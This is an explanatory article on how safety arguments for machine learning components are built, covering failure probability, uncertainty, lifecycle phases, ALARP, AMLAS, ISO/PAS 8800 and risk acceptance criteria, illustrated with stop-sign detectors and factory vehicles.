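# Safety arguments for machine learning components: the AI lifecycle and testing as evidence about safety-related uncertainty

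## Safety arguments, machine learning components and safety-related uncertainty

A safety argument, also called a safety case or assurance case, is a structured set of claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence intended to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write one when a system can injure people and a checklist cannot establish whether it is safe enough. It allows someone outside the project, such as a regulator or independent assessor, to follow the reasoning and look for flaws.

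Machine learning components are hard to certify by checklist. Each is part of a larger system and consists of a function learned from data and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Software that finds road signs in camera images is a common example. As Kläs (2018) points out in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, developers can specify the behaviour of such a component only in part. They cannot guarantee that it will behave as expected in every case, and its inner structure rarely follows human intuition. Some errors will therefore remain, and whoever writes the safety argument has to establish how often they can contribute to harm.

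### Claims, evidence, inferences and assumptions

The standard vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE. The current edition of their joint standard 15026-1, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that provides "a convincing and sound argument for a claim" on the basis of tangible evidence in a given context. "Sound" has its logical meaning, that the conclusion follows from the premises and all the premises are true.

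The 2019 edition, as quoted in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022), required only that the artefact support the contention that its top-level claim holds, with systematic argumentation, evidence and explicit assumptions. Taken literally, the newer requirement looks too strict for any argument from samples to meet. Nobody can verify a premise such as "the test images are representative" beyond doubt, and an assessor can at most judge how credible it is.

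In a safety argument, evidence is the data the argument refers to, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits. An inference is a step that derives one claim from others. A claim is a true-or-false statement. ISO/IEC/IEEE require it to limit the value of a well-defined property, to limit the uncertainty about whether the value stays within that limit, and to hold under stated conditions for a stated time.

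### The stop-sign detector

Kläs and colleagues use a deliberately simple example, a vehicle that has to stop at intersections with a stop sign. One of its components receives a camera image and reports whether the image shows a stop sign.

The component can report a stop sign that is not there, and the car then stops unnecessarily. The example treats this as harmless, which is debatable because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. The component can also miss a sign, and the car may then cross without stopping. The example counts this as a safety-related failure only if the component gives no warning that its answer may be wrong. With a warning, the rest of the system can slow down, consult another source or ask the driver to take over. Even without one, the car may combine the camera with other sources of information and stop anyway, so the failure need not lead to a hazard.

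The target application scope, meaning the conditions for which the developers specify the component, is "public streets in Germany". The accepted bound on the probability of a safety-related failure is 0.002, or two in a thousand images, counting only images that show a stop sign. The confidence level is 0.9999. Together these nearly make a claim of the kind that the standard describes, with a property, a limit, a limit on uncertainty and a condition, but without the period for which the claim holds.

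A small safety argument for this claim could look like this:

- Claim: on public streets in Germany, the component misses a stop sign without a warning with a probability of at most 0.002.
  - Claim: the component failed rarely enough in a test.
    - Evidence: its results on 100,000 images of stop signs.
  - Claim: the test images represent the stop signs that cars meet on German streets.
    - Evidence: a record of where and when the cameras took them.
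  - Claim: the labels of the test images are correct.
    - Evidence: the agreement between several people who labelled the same images.
  - Assumption: the cars stay in Germany and the signs keep their design.

The tree shows which steps of the argument an assessor can challenge. If all the images come from Munich in summer, the test result is still true, but the claim at the top no longer follows from it. A complete argument would also have to show that the developers reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning to the point where the cost of reducing it further would have been disproportionate to the benefit.

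### Why standards give software no failure probability

The claim at the top of the tree contains a probability, which is unusual for software. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, sets numerical targets for whole safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a book chapter on the statistics behind the standard, reproduces these targets. A function that acts only on demand must have fewer than one dangerous failure in ten demands at the lowest of four safety integrity levels, and fewer than one in 10,000 at the highest. For functions that work continuously, the limits run from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours to one in 100 million. Engineers can divide such a target among the parts of the function, but in practice they give a share only to the hardware.

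Civil aviation follows the same pattern. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes how aircraft developers set an upper limit on the average probability of an adverse event and allocate it down through the system to individual hardware items. Software instead gets a development assurance level, which prescribes how rigorously the developers must work and rises with the severity of a failure's possible effects. The aviation guidelines deliberately avoid the notion of a failure probability for software.

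Both practices rest on a distinction between random and systematic failures. Hardware fails at random times because it degrades, as when a relay wears out after some unknown number of switchings. Such failures can be quantified because equipment with many components fails "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (i.e. random) times", according to a passage of IEC 61508 quoted in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a system-safety mailing list. A systematic failure occurs consistently under particular conditions, and anyone who recreates the conditions can usually reproduce it. Its cause lies in the specification, design, manufacture or use of the item. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February does so on every such date and in every copy.

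IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic, and the rate of such failures cannot be accurately predicted. Developers must therefore prevent faults, find them and make the system tolerate those that remain. Machine learning failures will probably continue to be treated as systematic for now. The third edition, still in development, classes artificial intelligence as a software technology and adds little about it beyond requirements on hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance.

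Kläs and colleagues build their case on a gap in this scheme. A failure caused by a design fault is still a failure of the safety function, so systematic faults use up part of the function's target even if nobody counts them. One may hope that careful work leaves few such faults in conventional software. A learned model very likely keeps some, and there are well-developed techniques for estimating how often the remaining faults in learned models will cause failures.

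### The failure probability of a deterministic model

A model that has stopped learning is a fixed function, so it always gives the same answer for the same image, right or wrong. It may therefore seem odd to speak of chance, and some engineers have concluded that statistics has no place in analyzing software failures.

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* replies that the process delivering inputs to the software may well be random, in which case the failures form a random process too, even though the software always fails on the same inputs. For the stop-sign detector, the randomness is in which sign comes next on the road, from what angle and in what light.

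Pai turns this into a definition. Let P(x) be the probability that the component meets input x in use; the whole distribution is the operational profile. Let w(x) be 1 if the model is wrong on x and 0 if it is right. The failure probability is then

p = Σ w(x) · P(x),

with the sum running over all possible inputs. Nothing in w is random. The number p is simply the share of the operational profile on which the model is wrong. Pai counts every wrong answer as a failure. For a safety argument, w(x) is 1 only where the outcome is a safety-related failure, and for the detector the profile covers only images that contain a stop sign.

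Some invented numbers show how the sum behaves.

| Condition | Share of stop-sign images | Missed without a warning | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 90% | 0.05% | 0.00045 |
| Rain | 9% | 0.5% | 0.00045 |
| Snow on the sign | 1% | 10% | 0.00100 |
| All | 100% | | 0.00190 |

This detector barely meets the bound of 0.002. If a hard winter doubles the share of snowy signs to 2%, and the share of clear views falls to match, the failure probability rises to about 0.0029. The detector then misses its bound, although the model is unchanged and every car is still in Germany. The failure probability therefore applies to one version of the model under one operational profile. Changed software counts as a new item in reliability terms, so a retrained detector has its own failure probability.

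The definition moves the difficulty that IEC 61508 warns about rather than refuting the warning. Predicting the failures of a deterministic component requires knowing its operational profile, or at least being able to draw a fair sample from it. Pai therefore considers a careful description of the input distribution a key requirement and notes that the failure probability stays constant only as long as that distribution does.

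A camera approaching a sign takes many pictures of nearly the same scene, so a model that misses the sign in one picture is likely to miss it in the next. The formula gives the chance of failure on a single image drawn at random from the profile. The chance of missing the sign in two successive frames may be many times higher than the square of that figure.

### Three meanings of uncertainty

The literature uses the word "uncertainty" for at least three things, and a reader who mixes them up will misjudge an argument badly.

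Safety-related uncertainty is the probability of failure, which is 0.0019 in the table. It depends on the component and the road. Developers can lower it by improving the model or adding a mechanism that flags doubtful answers, but not by testing for longer.

But nobody knows this number. A tester sees only a finite sample, which may by chance contain unusually few failures. The confidence level limits this statistical doubt. At a level of 0.9999, the test procedure has at most a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly confirming that the component meets its bound. More test images reduce the doubt but do not make the car any safer.

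In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) use the term "assurance uncertainty" for doubt about the safety argument itself. The labels may be wrong, a step in the reasoning may not hold, or the top-level claim may be wrong or out of date. Burton and Herd also include statistical confidence under this term, but the remedies differ. Testing on ten times as many images considerably reduces the statistical uncertainty, but it doesn't address the concern that all the images come from the wrong roads.

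Burton and Herd order types of uncertainty on a scale taken from Dow's work. The first level is randomness inherent in the world, and the second is the doubt that a confidence interval expresses. The third is doubt about whether the evidence is complete, and the fourth is doubt about whether anyone understands the structure of the situation. At the fourth level, reliable numbers are no longer available and people have to rely on judgement. A confidence level of 0.9999 belongs only to the second level, so it does not entitle an assessor to be 99.99% sure that the detector is safe enough.

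### Where the failures come from

Kläs attributes the failures that make up the failure probability to three sources, layered like an onion: model fit, data quality and scope compliance. He and A. M. Vollmer had proposed this classification earlier.

Model fit is the core source of uncertainty. A learned model only approximates the true relation between image and sign, so it makes some errors even on sharp, well-lit pictures. Part of this error is irreducible. The rest comes from underfitting, where the model is too simple for its task, or overfitting, where it fits its training examples too closely. Developers have to trade these off, because a more complex model reduces underfitting but worsens overfitting. More training data helps reduce overfitting.

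Data quality adds the errors caused by degraded inputs, such as images with low resolution, poor light or bad focus. Kläs keeps this layer separate because knowing that an image is blurred does not help anyone recognise the sign in it, but does indicate that the answer is less reliable. Training tends to discard this information because it contributes nothing to the answer, which is a reason to estimate the uncertainty in a separate model. Pai instead takes a model's failure on degraded inputs as a sign that the scope and operational profile were poorly described, since both should include aberrant inputs from the start. The choice affects where these errors are counted more than it affects the total, provided that blurred images are included somewhere.

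Scope compliance is the likelihood that the component is working inside its target application scope. A detector tested on German traffic signs leaves its scope when the car drives in the United States. It can also leave its scope when the signs change. Kläs's example of a scope is all valid traffic signs in Germany as passenger cars perceived them in 2016, but Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs in 2017. Statisticians call such a change in the relation between input and correct answer concept drift. Because every test set consists of past data, concept drift eventually affects every component whose task depends on human conventions.

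In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues equate model fit with the probability of failure inside the scope, and scope compliance with the probability that the component is operating outside it. A representative sample of German streets includes rain and dirty lenses, so their figure for model fit seems to cover much of the data-quality layer. A test on German images can bound only the probability of failure inside the scope. Estimates of how often cars cross into France, or how soon the authorities will redesign the sign, have to come from fleet data and expert judgement.

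## How the argument is divided among the phases of the AI lifecycle

The small argument for the stop-sign detector supports the claim that the detector fails rarely enough. It leaves open whether the developers could easily have made the detector safer. A team whose detector already meets its bound might decline to spend another week collecting images, even if doing so would halve the number of missed signs. Another team might do everything anyone could reasonably ask and still end up with a detector that is too unsafe to put in a car.

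Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering draw the argument as a tree in *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*. The top claim is that the component is sufficiently safe. It depends on two claims, both of which must hold. One is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and the other is that the component meets a quantitative target, its accepted bound at the stated confidence level. Under each of the two claims, the tree lists the phases of the AI lifecycle that can supply evidence for it.

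### Why one claim is not enough

What is reasonably practicable depends on the state of the technology and on the application, including its business case. This is an advantage for machine learning, because methods improve so quickly that a fixed list of safety measures, of the kind that standards prescribe for conventional software, would soon be out of date. Under ALARP, developers have to adopt a safer solution once it becomes affordable.

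But a component can satisfy ALARP and still be too dangerous to use. Around 2019, a state-of-the-art traffic sign recogniser might get one stop sign in 200 wrong. If its developers could not reasonably have done better, it satisfied ALARP, but a car that relied on it would still have regularly ignored other people's right of way. Safety engineers therefore apply ALARP only to risks below a limit and treat any risk above it as unacceptable. The two-branch structure makes it a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the risk is below this limit.

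The limit comes from a comparison, such as with human drivers or the risks people already live with. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) lists ALARP alongside such comparisons among the principles behind acceptance criteria in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle function works as designed but not well enough. In the two-branch structure, developers need both ALARP and a criterion that yields a number, such as one of these comparisons.

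### What each phase can show

Driverless vehicles already carry material around factories. Their safety concept does not rely on machine learning, and their limited understanding of their surroundings restricts where they can work. A forklift driver does better by watching how people move, whether they make eye contact and whether they wave the forklift through. To do the same, a vehicle needs a component that recognises when a person has noticed it and is giving way. If the component misses such a signal, the vehicle waits, but if it detects a signal that nobody gave, the vehicle may drive into the person. Only the false detection is a safety-related failure, so the target limits false detections to at most one in N cases.

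Five phases make up the lifecycle of this component.

| Phase | Supports ALARP | Supports the quantitative target | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes | Yes | |
| Construction | Yes | No | Training data |
| Analysis | Yes | No | Analysis data |
| Testing | No | Yes | Test data |
| Operation | Yes | Yes | |

In the specification phase, the developers define the task, the target application scope, the safety target and constraints such as the available computing power. Most of this work is the same for any software. Developers who have misunderstood the task will put their effort in the wrong place, so ALARP depends on a good specification. The target depends on it even more directly, because the specification defines what counts as a failure and where the component has to work. For the factory vehicle, somebody has to decide whether a nod counts as giving way. Kläs and colleagues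 place two claims in this phase. The first is that the component's target and confidence level follow appropriately from the safety targets of the whole system, and the second is that the developers have defined the scope appropriately.

Construction is largely trial and error. The team chooses a type of model and a learning algorithm, fits the model to the training data, looks at the result and tries again. The work has no fixed pass mark, because it would make little sense for an assessor to insist on a particular network layout or a minimum number of training rounds. Instead, the team records what each measure achieves and stops when the benefit levels off. For example, it continues a random search for better hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, as long as the model shows reasonable improvement. The record of the search is then evidence for ALARP. It is not evidence that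 the model meets the target, because fitting a model to one set of data does not show how often it fails on other data.

Analysis and construction alternate in short cycles. The team investigates why the model gives the answers it does and measures its errors on data set aside for the purpose. These measurements cannot show that the model meets its target, because the team uses them to choose what to do next. Suppose that a team has 100 candidate models, that each fails on 1% of images, and that the team checks each on 1,000 images. The average model will show ten failures, but if the models fail independently, the best of the hundred will typically show about three. If the team picks that model and reports its score, it will claim a failure probability of 0.3% when the true figure is 1%.

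In the testing phase, the team stops trying to improve the component. It draws a sample that represents the target application scope, has not been used in construction or analysis, and is large enough for the confidence level. Testing does not make the component safer, so it contributes nothing to ALARP. Testing is hard to keep separate from analysis when a component fails, because the developers will want to see the failures and repair the model. Once they do, the data serve analysis, and the repaired component needs a fresh sample for testing.

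Operation covers deployment, use, maintenance and retirement. It supports ALARP when the operator collects data that help to improve the component, and when a runtime monitor flags situations in which the component is likely to be wrong, such as lighting that makes people appear to gesture. The target also needs evidence from operation, because the test result applies only within the scope that the sample represented. If the operator moves the vehicle to a cold store where everyone wears thick gloves, for example, a person or the system has to detect the change. Kläs and colleagues therefore require dependable estimates of how often the component works outside its scope, how often the system detects this, and how often a monitor catches a safety-related failure.

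The scheme's strictest rule is that construction and analysis never count towards the target. Careful development therefore does not lower the failure estimate, although most engineers would trust a carefully built component more than a hastily built one with the same test result. Bayesian methods can take this care into account.

### Separate data for training, analysis and testing

Unlike many descriptions of machine learning projects, the two-branch structure has no phase for collecting and preparing data, because teams collect data throughout a project and each phase needs data of a different quality. Instead, training data, analysis data and test data each have their own lifecycle, which runs parallel to the phases and includes its own quality measures.

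The difference between training and test data matters most for rare cases. A team may fill its training data with examples of people in wheelchairs or people carrying ladders if this helps the model learn. In the test data, these cases must appear about as often as the vehicle encounters them, or the team must correct for the mismatch. The test data must also be new to the component, and their labels must be correct.

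Kläs and colleagues conclude that a team cannot assume the remaining defects in its data are negligible just because it has reduced them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They point to a study by Northcutt and colleagues of label errors in machine learning test sets. The team has to include the remaining defects when it calculates the failure probability.

### How much effort the two claims demand

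A diagram relates the two claims to cost, with effort on the horizontal axis and safety-related uncertainty on the vertical axis. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, because the cheap and effective measures come first. ALARP corresponds to the slope at which further spending improves safety so little that nobody can reasonably demand it. The accepted bound is a horizontal line, and the component meets the bound where the curve crosses it.

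The developers must also show that the component meets the bound. A component exactly on the bound will almost always fail a test at a confidence level of 0.9999, because the test is designed to reject components that are no better than the bound. The developers must therefore go further along the curve, until the component is better than the bound by a margin that their test can detect. This last point is the furthest to the right in the diagram and determines the investment.

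The following figures for the factory vehicle are invented to illustrate how the claims interact. Before any of these measures is applied, the component wrongly detects a signal in 20 of 1,000 cases.

| Measure | Cost | False detections per 1,000 cases afterwards | Reduction per €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More images from the factory | €40,000 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Search for better hyperparameters | €10,000 | 6 | 2.0 |
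| Images of rare postures and clothing | €50,000 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Second camera | €100,000 | 1 | 0.2 |

Suppose everyone agrees that a measure is worth its price if it prevents at least 0.5 false detections per 1,000 cases for every €10,000. ALARP then requires the first three measures but not the camera. If the accepted bound is 10 per 1,000, the first measure is enough to meet it, but ALARP still requires the other two. If the bound is 2 per 1,000, the three measures satisfy ALARP but don't meet the bound, so the team may not put the vehicle into service. It can buy the camera, narrow the vehicle's tasks or give up the project. Whether to build a product that costs more to make safe than is reasonably practicable is a commercial question, outside the safety argument.

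The stopping rule in this example has two difficulties. First, somebody has to set the reasonable ratio, and no standard gives one for false detections per euro, so it would have to be based on the harm that a false detection can do. Second, when the benefit levels off, that shows only that one measure has stopped yielding improvements. A hyperparameter search may stop helping because the training images are poor, in which case the sensible next step is to collect better images. The rule therefore works only if the team keeps considering different measures.

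### Completeness and the reach of evidence

When judging any division of a safety argument, it helps to ask whether its author can show that the parts make up the whole argument. It also helps to ask whether the evidence at the lowest level, such as the result of one experiment on the model, supports the claim at the top.

Several earlier arguments start from known weaknesses of machine learning. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton argued in 2018 that a function does what its designers intend if they have sufficiently reduced three root causes of poor performance, including an incomplete specification. In 2020 Schwalbe and colleagues organised the argument for deep neural networks around four weaknesses: their workings are opaque, they sometimes perform badly, their internal logic may be wrong, and they are unstable. Nobody can show that such a list is complete, so an argument can address every listed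 weakness and still omit one that causes a death.

Wozniak and colleagues, also in 2020, followed the reasoning used for conventional parts in ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard for malfunctions of electronics and software. They split a safety requirement into smaller ones and argued that the developers had met these, acquired appropriate data, designed a suitable model, and implemented and trained it properly. This argument is tidier, but its completeness is still hard to show, because a requirement such as "recognise a pedestrian" does not break down into sub-requirements as "close the valve within two seconds" does.

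Even a simple safety argument can omit a necessary claim. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) give the example of an automated truck that leaves the conditions it was designed for. Their template includes the claims that the truck correctly reads conditions such as road type and snowfall, and that it recognises when they are no longer permissible. The template omits the requirement that the truck then carry out the manoeuvre that brings it to a safe state, which they add only when they adapt the template to the truck.

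The second question is equally hard to answer for these arguments. Neuron coverage, for example, measures how much of a network the test inputs activate, but neither experience nor experiment has established whether 90% coverage is enough for a given application, or how the number of accidents would differ between 80% and 90%. The Fraunhofer researchers attribute both problems to the arguments leaving their criterion of acceptable risk implicit or mixing several criteria, so that nobody can tell what a piece of evidence has to show.

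A list of lifecycle phases can be complete in a way that a list of weaknesses cannot, because every measure takes place in some phase. A complete list guarantees that construction has a place in the argument, but not that the team thought of the right measures during construction. The structure does better at relating evidence to the safety target. The test estimates the quantity that the target limits, and measures such as neuron coverage need no threshold because they only have to show that further effort would bring little benefit.

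The structure's designers acknowledge two possible objections. One is that the ALARP claim relies on immature knowledge about which measures work, and in which combination. A team cannot show that it has done everything reasonable if the field does not know what is effective. The other is that quantitative arguments are not backed by practical experience or empirical evidence. The designers propose to collect data during operation, monitor the market and use both to check the reasoning, until a body of knowledge exists that standards can adopt. This is a fair long-term answer, but it is less useful to the first operators because their vehicles supply the data.

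### AMLAS

The most detailed guidance is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages: defining the scope of the safety argument, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. The stages comprise 17 activities, and in the last activity of each stage the developers use the documents produced in that stage to complete a template for that part of the argument. If verification shows that the model fails under some condition, they return to an earlier stage, which may mean collecting more data or changing the requirements.

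The top claim in AMLAS is that, in a defined environment, the component satisfies the system safety requirements allocated to it. The argument then splits into one part about development and one about deployment. Much of the work is translating system safety requirements into requirements on the model. In one example, an object detection component must identify pedestrians at a crossing in their correct position when the car is 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a requirement that no rectangle it draws around a pedestrian be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest rectangle that contains the whole pedestrian.

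Such a rule is easy to check, which answers half of the second question. The other half is whether a car is safe enough if its rectangles are at most 10% too large. AMLAS has a step for validating the translated requirements, but it explicitly assumes that the original requirements are correct. Evidence for that assumption belongs in the safety argument for the whole system, as do the acceptable risk targets. ALARP also has to be addressed there, because the top claim of the component's argument is only that the component meets its requirements.

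AMLAS addresses completeness in more depth at each stage than the two-branch structure does. In its forerunner, *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues attach a separate argument to each ingredient of the main one, including the requirements, the data, the model and the test results. Data have to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A model has to perform well, withstand small disturbances and be interpretable. The developers also log every change to the training process and the reason for it, which would be good evidence for ALARP. But the developers would still have to show that these lists of desirable properties are complete.

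Picardi and colleagues and the Fraunhofer group agree that the developers must not see the final test data, but they want to use the data for different purposes. In York's forerunner of AMLAS, a separate assurance team builds the verification set and looks for difficult and rare cases. This is a good way to find faults but a poor way to estimate the probability of failure on the road, because hard cases are more common in the set than in use. A project that needs to do both will have to keep two sets, or record how much more often each kind of case appears in the set than in use and weight the results accordingly.

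The journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), keeps the six stages. It works through the example of a traffic sign detector and reports uses of the method in healthcare, cars and aerospace. It mainly covers traditional components, such as convolutional neural networks that classify images, rather than generative models such as large language models.

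### Burton's four categories of evidence

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, divides the argument by what the evidence is about. He starts from a chain of causes. Limits in the training data or the model's design leave the model with insufficiencies. Certain inputs, which he calls triggering conditions, expose an insufficiency, and the model makes an error. If the steps after the model do not catch the error, it becomes a safety-related failure. Each category of evidence bears on part of this chain:

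- direct measurement of how often the whole component fails
- evaluation of the model's insufficiencies, such as where its errors cluster and how small a disturbance causes one
- measures during operation, judged by the share of dangerous errors that they catch
- measures during design, such as better training data or a narrower scope

Burton writes the inference as a formula. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the measured properties of the model and VT₁ to VTₙ the values that they have to reach. Let λ be the failure rate and AC the lowest acceptable probability that the component behaves safely, which would be 0.998 for the stop-sign detector. The argument is then

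(E₁ ≥ VT₁ and E₂ ≥ VT₂ and … and Eₙ ≥ VTₙ) ⇒ 1 − λ ≥ AC.

The arrow stands for an inductive inference, in which the left side makes the right side credible without proving it. Burton calls this a "leap of faith" and sees the challenge of safety assurance as making it as small as possible. A later version of the formula adds the required detection rate of each measure during operation.

His pedestrian detector shows why the categories depend on one another. Isolated errors do little harm if the software can smooth them out over several images, but a run of consecutive errors may go unnoticed. Missed pedestrians may be harder to catch afterwards than false alarms are to filter out, so the developers may have to tune the model to miss fewer people and accept more false alarms. An overall accuracy score would not show this trade-off.

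Burton's direct measurement resembles the testing phase, and his evaluation of insufficiencies resembles analysis. In the two-branch structure, a test on representative data supports the quantitative claim, with corrections for what happens in operation. Burton, however, holds that direct measurement will typically not suffice, because nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs on public roads, failures are not spread evenly over it, and a sample can miss the rare conditions that trigger them. In his view, evidence about the model's weaknesses therefore has to strengthen the inference from test results.

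Both positions are partly right. Unevenly spread failures alone do not invalidate a test on a truly random sample, but nobody has such a sample of future traffic. Burton is right that knowing a model's weaknesses helps here, for example by showing that snow matters and that the sample contains hardly any. But he offers no rule for turning a robustness score into a change in the estimated failure rate. His formula shows the gap between low-level evidence and the top claim more explicitly than most arguments do, but it does not close that gap. The completeness problem also remains, because somebody has to choose the n properties.

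Burton writes that safety engineers have described processes and argument structures without detailed criteria for the evidence, and that machine learning researchers have optimised single properties without making clear whether the result could ever be safe enough. He wants researchers who propose a safety method to show that it lowers the overall rate of safety-related failures.

### The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

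Burton also urged the committees then drafting the first standards to adopt a causal model, and the road-vehicle committee did. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. It contains a causal model of insufficiencies, a chapter on safety arguments with categories of evidence, and a reference lifecycle. The committee considered detailed requirements impossible because applications differ too much and the technology changes too fast. It concentrated instead on principles that each project can use to build its own argument, and added an example structure in an annex.

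The lifecycle begins with a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, which is outside the document's scope. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) explains that the vehicle's developers allocate safety requirements to the AI system, which consists of one or more models and the processing around them. The AI developers refine these requirements, choose a technology and an architecture, and train the model. They then verify that the AI system meets its own requirements, integrate it, and validate that it does what the vehicle needs. Safety analysis traces errors found in testing to their causes. During operation, the manufacturer collects field data, re-evaluates the argument and, where necessary, retrains and re-approves the model. Datasets have their own lifecycle, from requirements through design and validation to maintenance.

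If the AI system cannot meet a requirement, or meets it only for some inputs, its developers report this to the vehicle's developers, who can restrict the operating conditions or add a second sensor. Skoglund and colleagues describe such a change for a learned estimator of a battery's charge. A simple conventional monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the estimator's output before the battery overheats. The strictest safety requirements then apply to the monitor, which engineers know how to verify. For any failure that the monitor cannot catch, safety still depends partly on the learned component.

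Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives a worked example that takes a stop-sign detector through the phases up to verification. The detector has to find a stop sign in the right place in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of one, locate signs to within 1.2 metres, and, when a frame contains no sign, report none more than 99% of the time. Hawkins turns these into a single requirement for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score for object detectors combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position.

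The data consist of about 52,000 images from German roads, although the vehicle is meant to drive in Britain. The team removes signs that do not exist in Britain. Heavy rain is too rare in the collection, so the team also adds synthetic images. It trains many candidate models, narrows them down with an internal test set and selects one for its balance of false alarms and missed signs. People who took no part in development then assemble the verification data, including extra images of extreme conditions. The selected model's score stays above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale.

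This example is a useful illustration of how the documents fit together, but it would be weak evidence for a failure probability. Two models with the same combined score can miss very different numbers of signs, so Hawkins says that the team has to justify the threshold against all three original requirements. A haze level of 0.5 means little until someone has related it to visibility in metres and to how often such fog occurs on British roads. The requirement sets no confidence level, and the additional difficult images make the verification data deliberately unrepresentative. Even with foreign signs removed, images of German roads still look different from British ones.

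Some learned components never enter this process. ISO 26262 rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and components whose hazards rate low need only ordinary quality management. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm give the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If its perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go when they should be steering. The hazard analysis under ISO 26262 required only quality management, because the driver remains responsible. A separate analysis under ISO 21448 found that the same event could cause severe injuries. A team that relies only on the ISO 26262 analysis may never write a safety argument for the software.

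### Where the standards stand

Standards in this field have changed quickly. In November 2024, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al.) reported 102 relevant standards in preparation and still listed ISO/PAS 8800 as under development. ISO published it the following month. ISO has marked it for revision since 10 February 2026, but abandoned two preliminary proposals for successors, 8800-1 and 8800-2, the latter on 16 March 2026. The first edition is therefore still the one that developers can use.

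ISO/TS 5083, on the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, was also still a draft in Ullrich's survey and was published in 2025. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on functional safety and AI for all industries, dates from 2024. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, focuses on the safety argument. Loba and colleagues cite its 2023 edition and add that a 2022 EU regulation requires a safety argument for the approval of automated vehicles.

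Loba and colleagues also warn against writing the argument last, which they find is common in the car industry. A team that gathers evidence first tends to build its argument around whatever evidence it has. ISO/PAS 8800 treats the argument as work for the whole lifecycle, so a team that finds a claim missing can still change the design.

The lifecycle nevertheless depends on a numerical target set outside it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper adds that existing standards do not provide this breakdown for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions and ask a human to take over when necessary. AMLAS and the two-branch structure also take their targets from outside.

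## Safety analysis: where the accepted bound comes from

Engineers derive an accepted bound, such as the stop-sign detector's 0.002, in two steps. They first use a criterion of acceptable risk to set a limit for the whole system, then calculate how much of the permitted risk the learned component may cause.

### Minimum endogenous mortality, GAMAB and positive risk balance

German engineers apply the minimum endogenous mortality criterion to transport systems. In their lecture slides *Risk acceptance criteria*, Haugen and Rausand start from deaths with technological causes. They count work, machines, transport and sport among these causes. In developed countries, deaths from these causes are rarest between the ages of 5 and 15, at about 2×10⁻⁴ per person per year. A new system may add at most 10⁻⁵, or one death a year among 100,000 people. The limit is a twentieth of the minimum because everyone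 is exposed to several technical systems at once.

The limit falls as death rates fall, and the older figure uses rates from the 1980s. In *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019) take the minimum death rate from recent mortality tables, which occurs at about age ten, and derive a limit of 2.5×10⁻⁶ per person per year.

GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". Under this French rule, a new guided transport system must pose no more risk than any equivalent existing system. "Globally" means that only the total risk counts, so a new metro may have more door accidents than the old one if fewer collisions offset them.

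Positive risk balance applies the same idea to tasks that people now do. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving wrote in 2017 that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the safety work behind BMW's first car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, gives an example with made-up accident statistics. In a billion hours of manual driving in such jams, 140 people suffer severe injuries and 10 die, so the rate of severe or fatal injuries is 150/10⁹, or 1.5×10⁻⁷ per hour. Counting only the crashes it causes, the automated system has to stay below this rate by a safety factor, and likewise below the rates for deaths alone and for injuries of any severity.

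Minimum endogenous mortality is the strictest of the criteria for German motorways. Figures from Junietz and colleagues imply that driving 4,000 kilometres a year there carries a yearly risk of death of about 6×10⁻⁶. That is more than twice the criterion's limit of 2.5×10⁻⁶, even though motorways are among the safest places to drive. An automated car could therefore be safer than human drivers and still exceed the limit.

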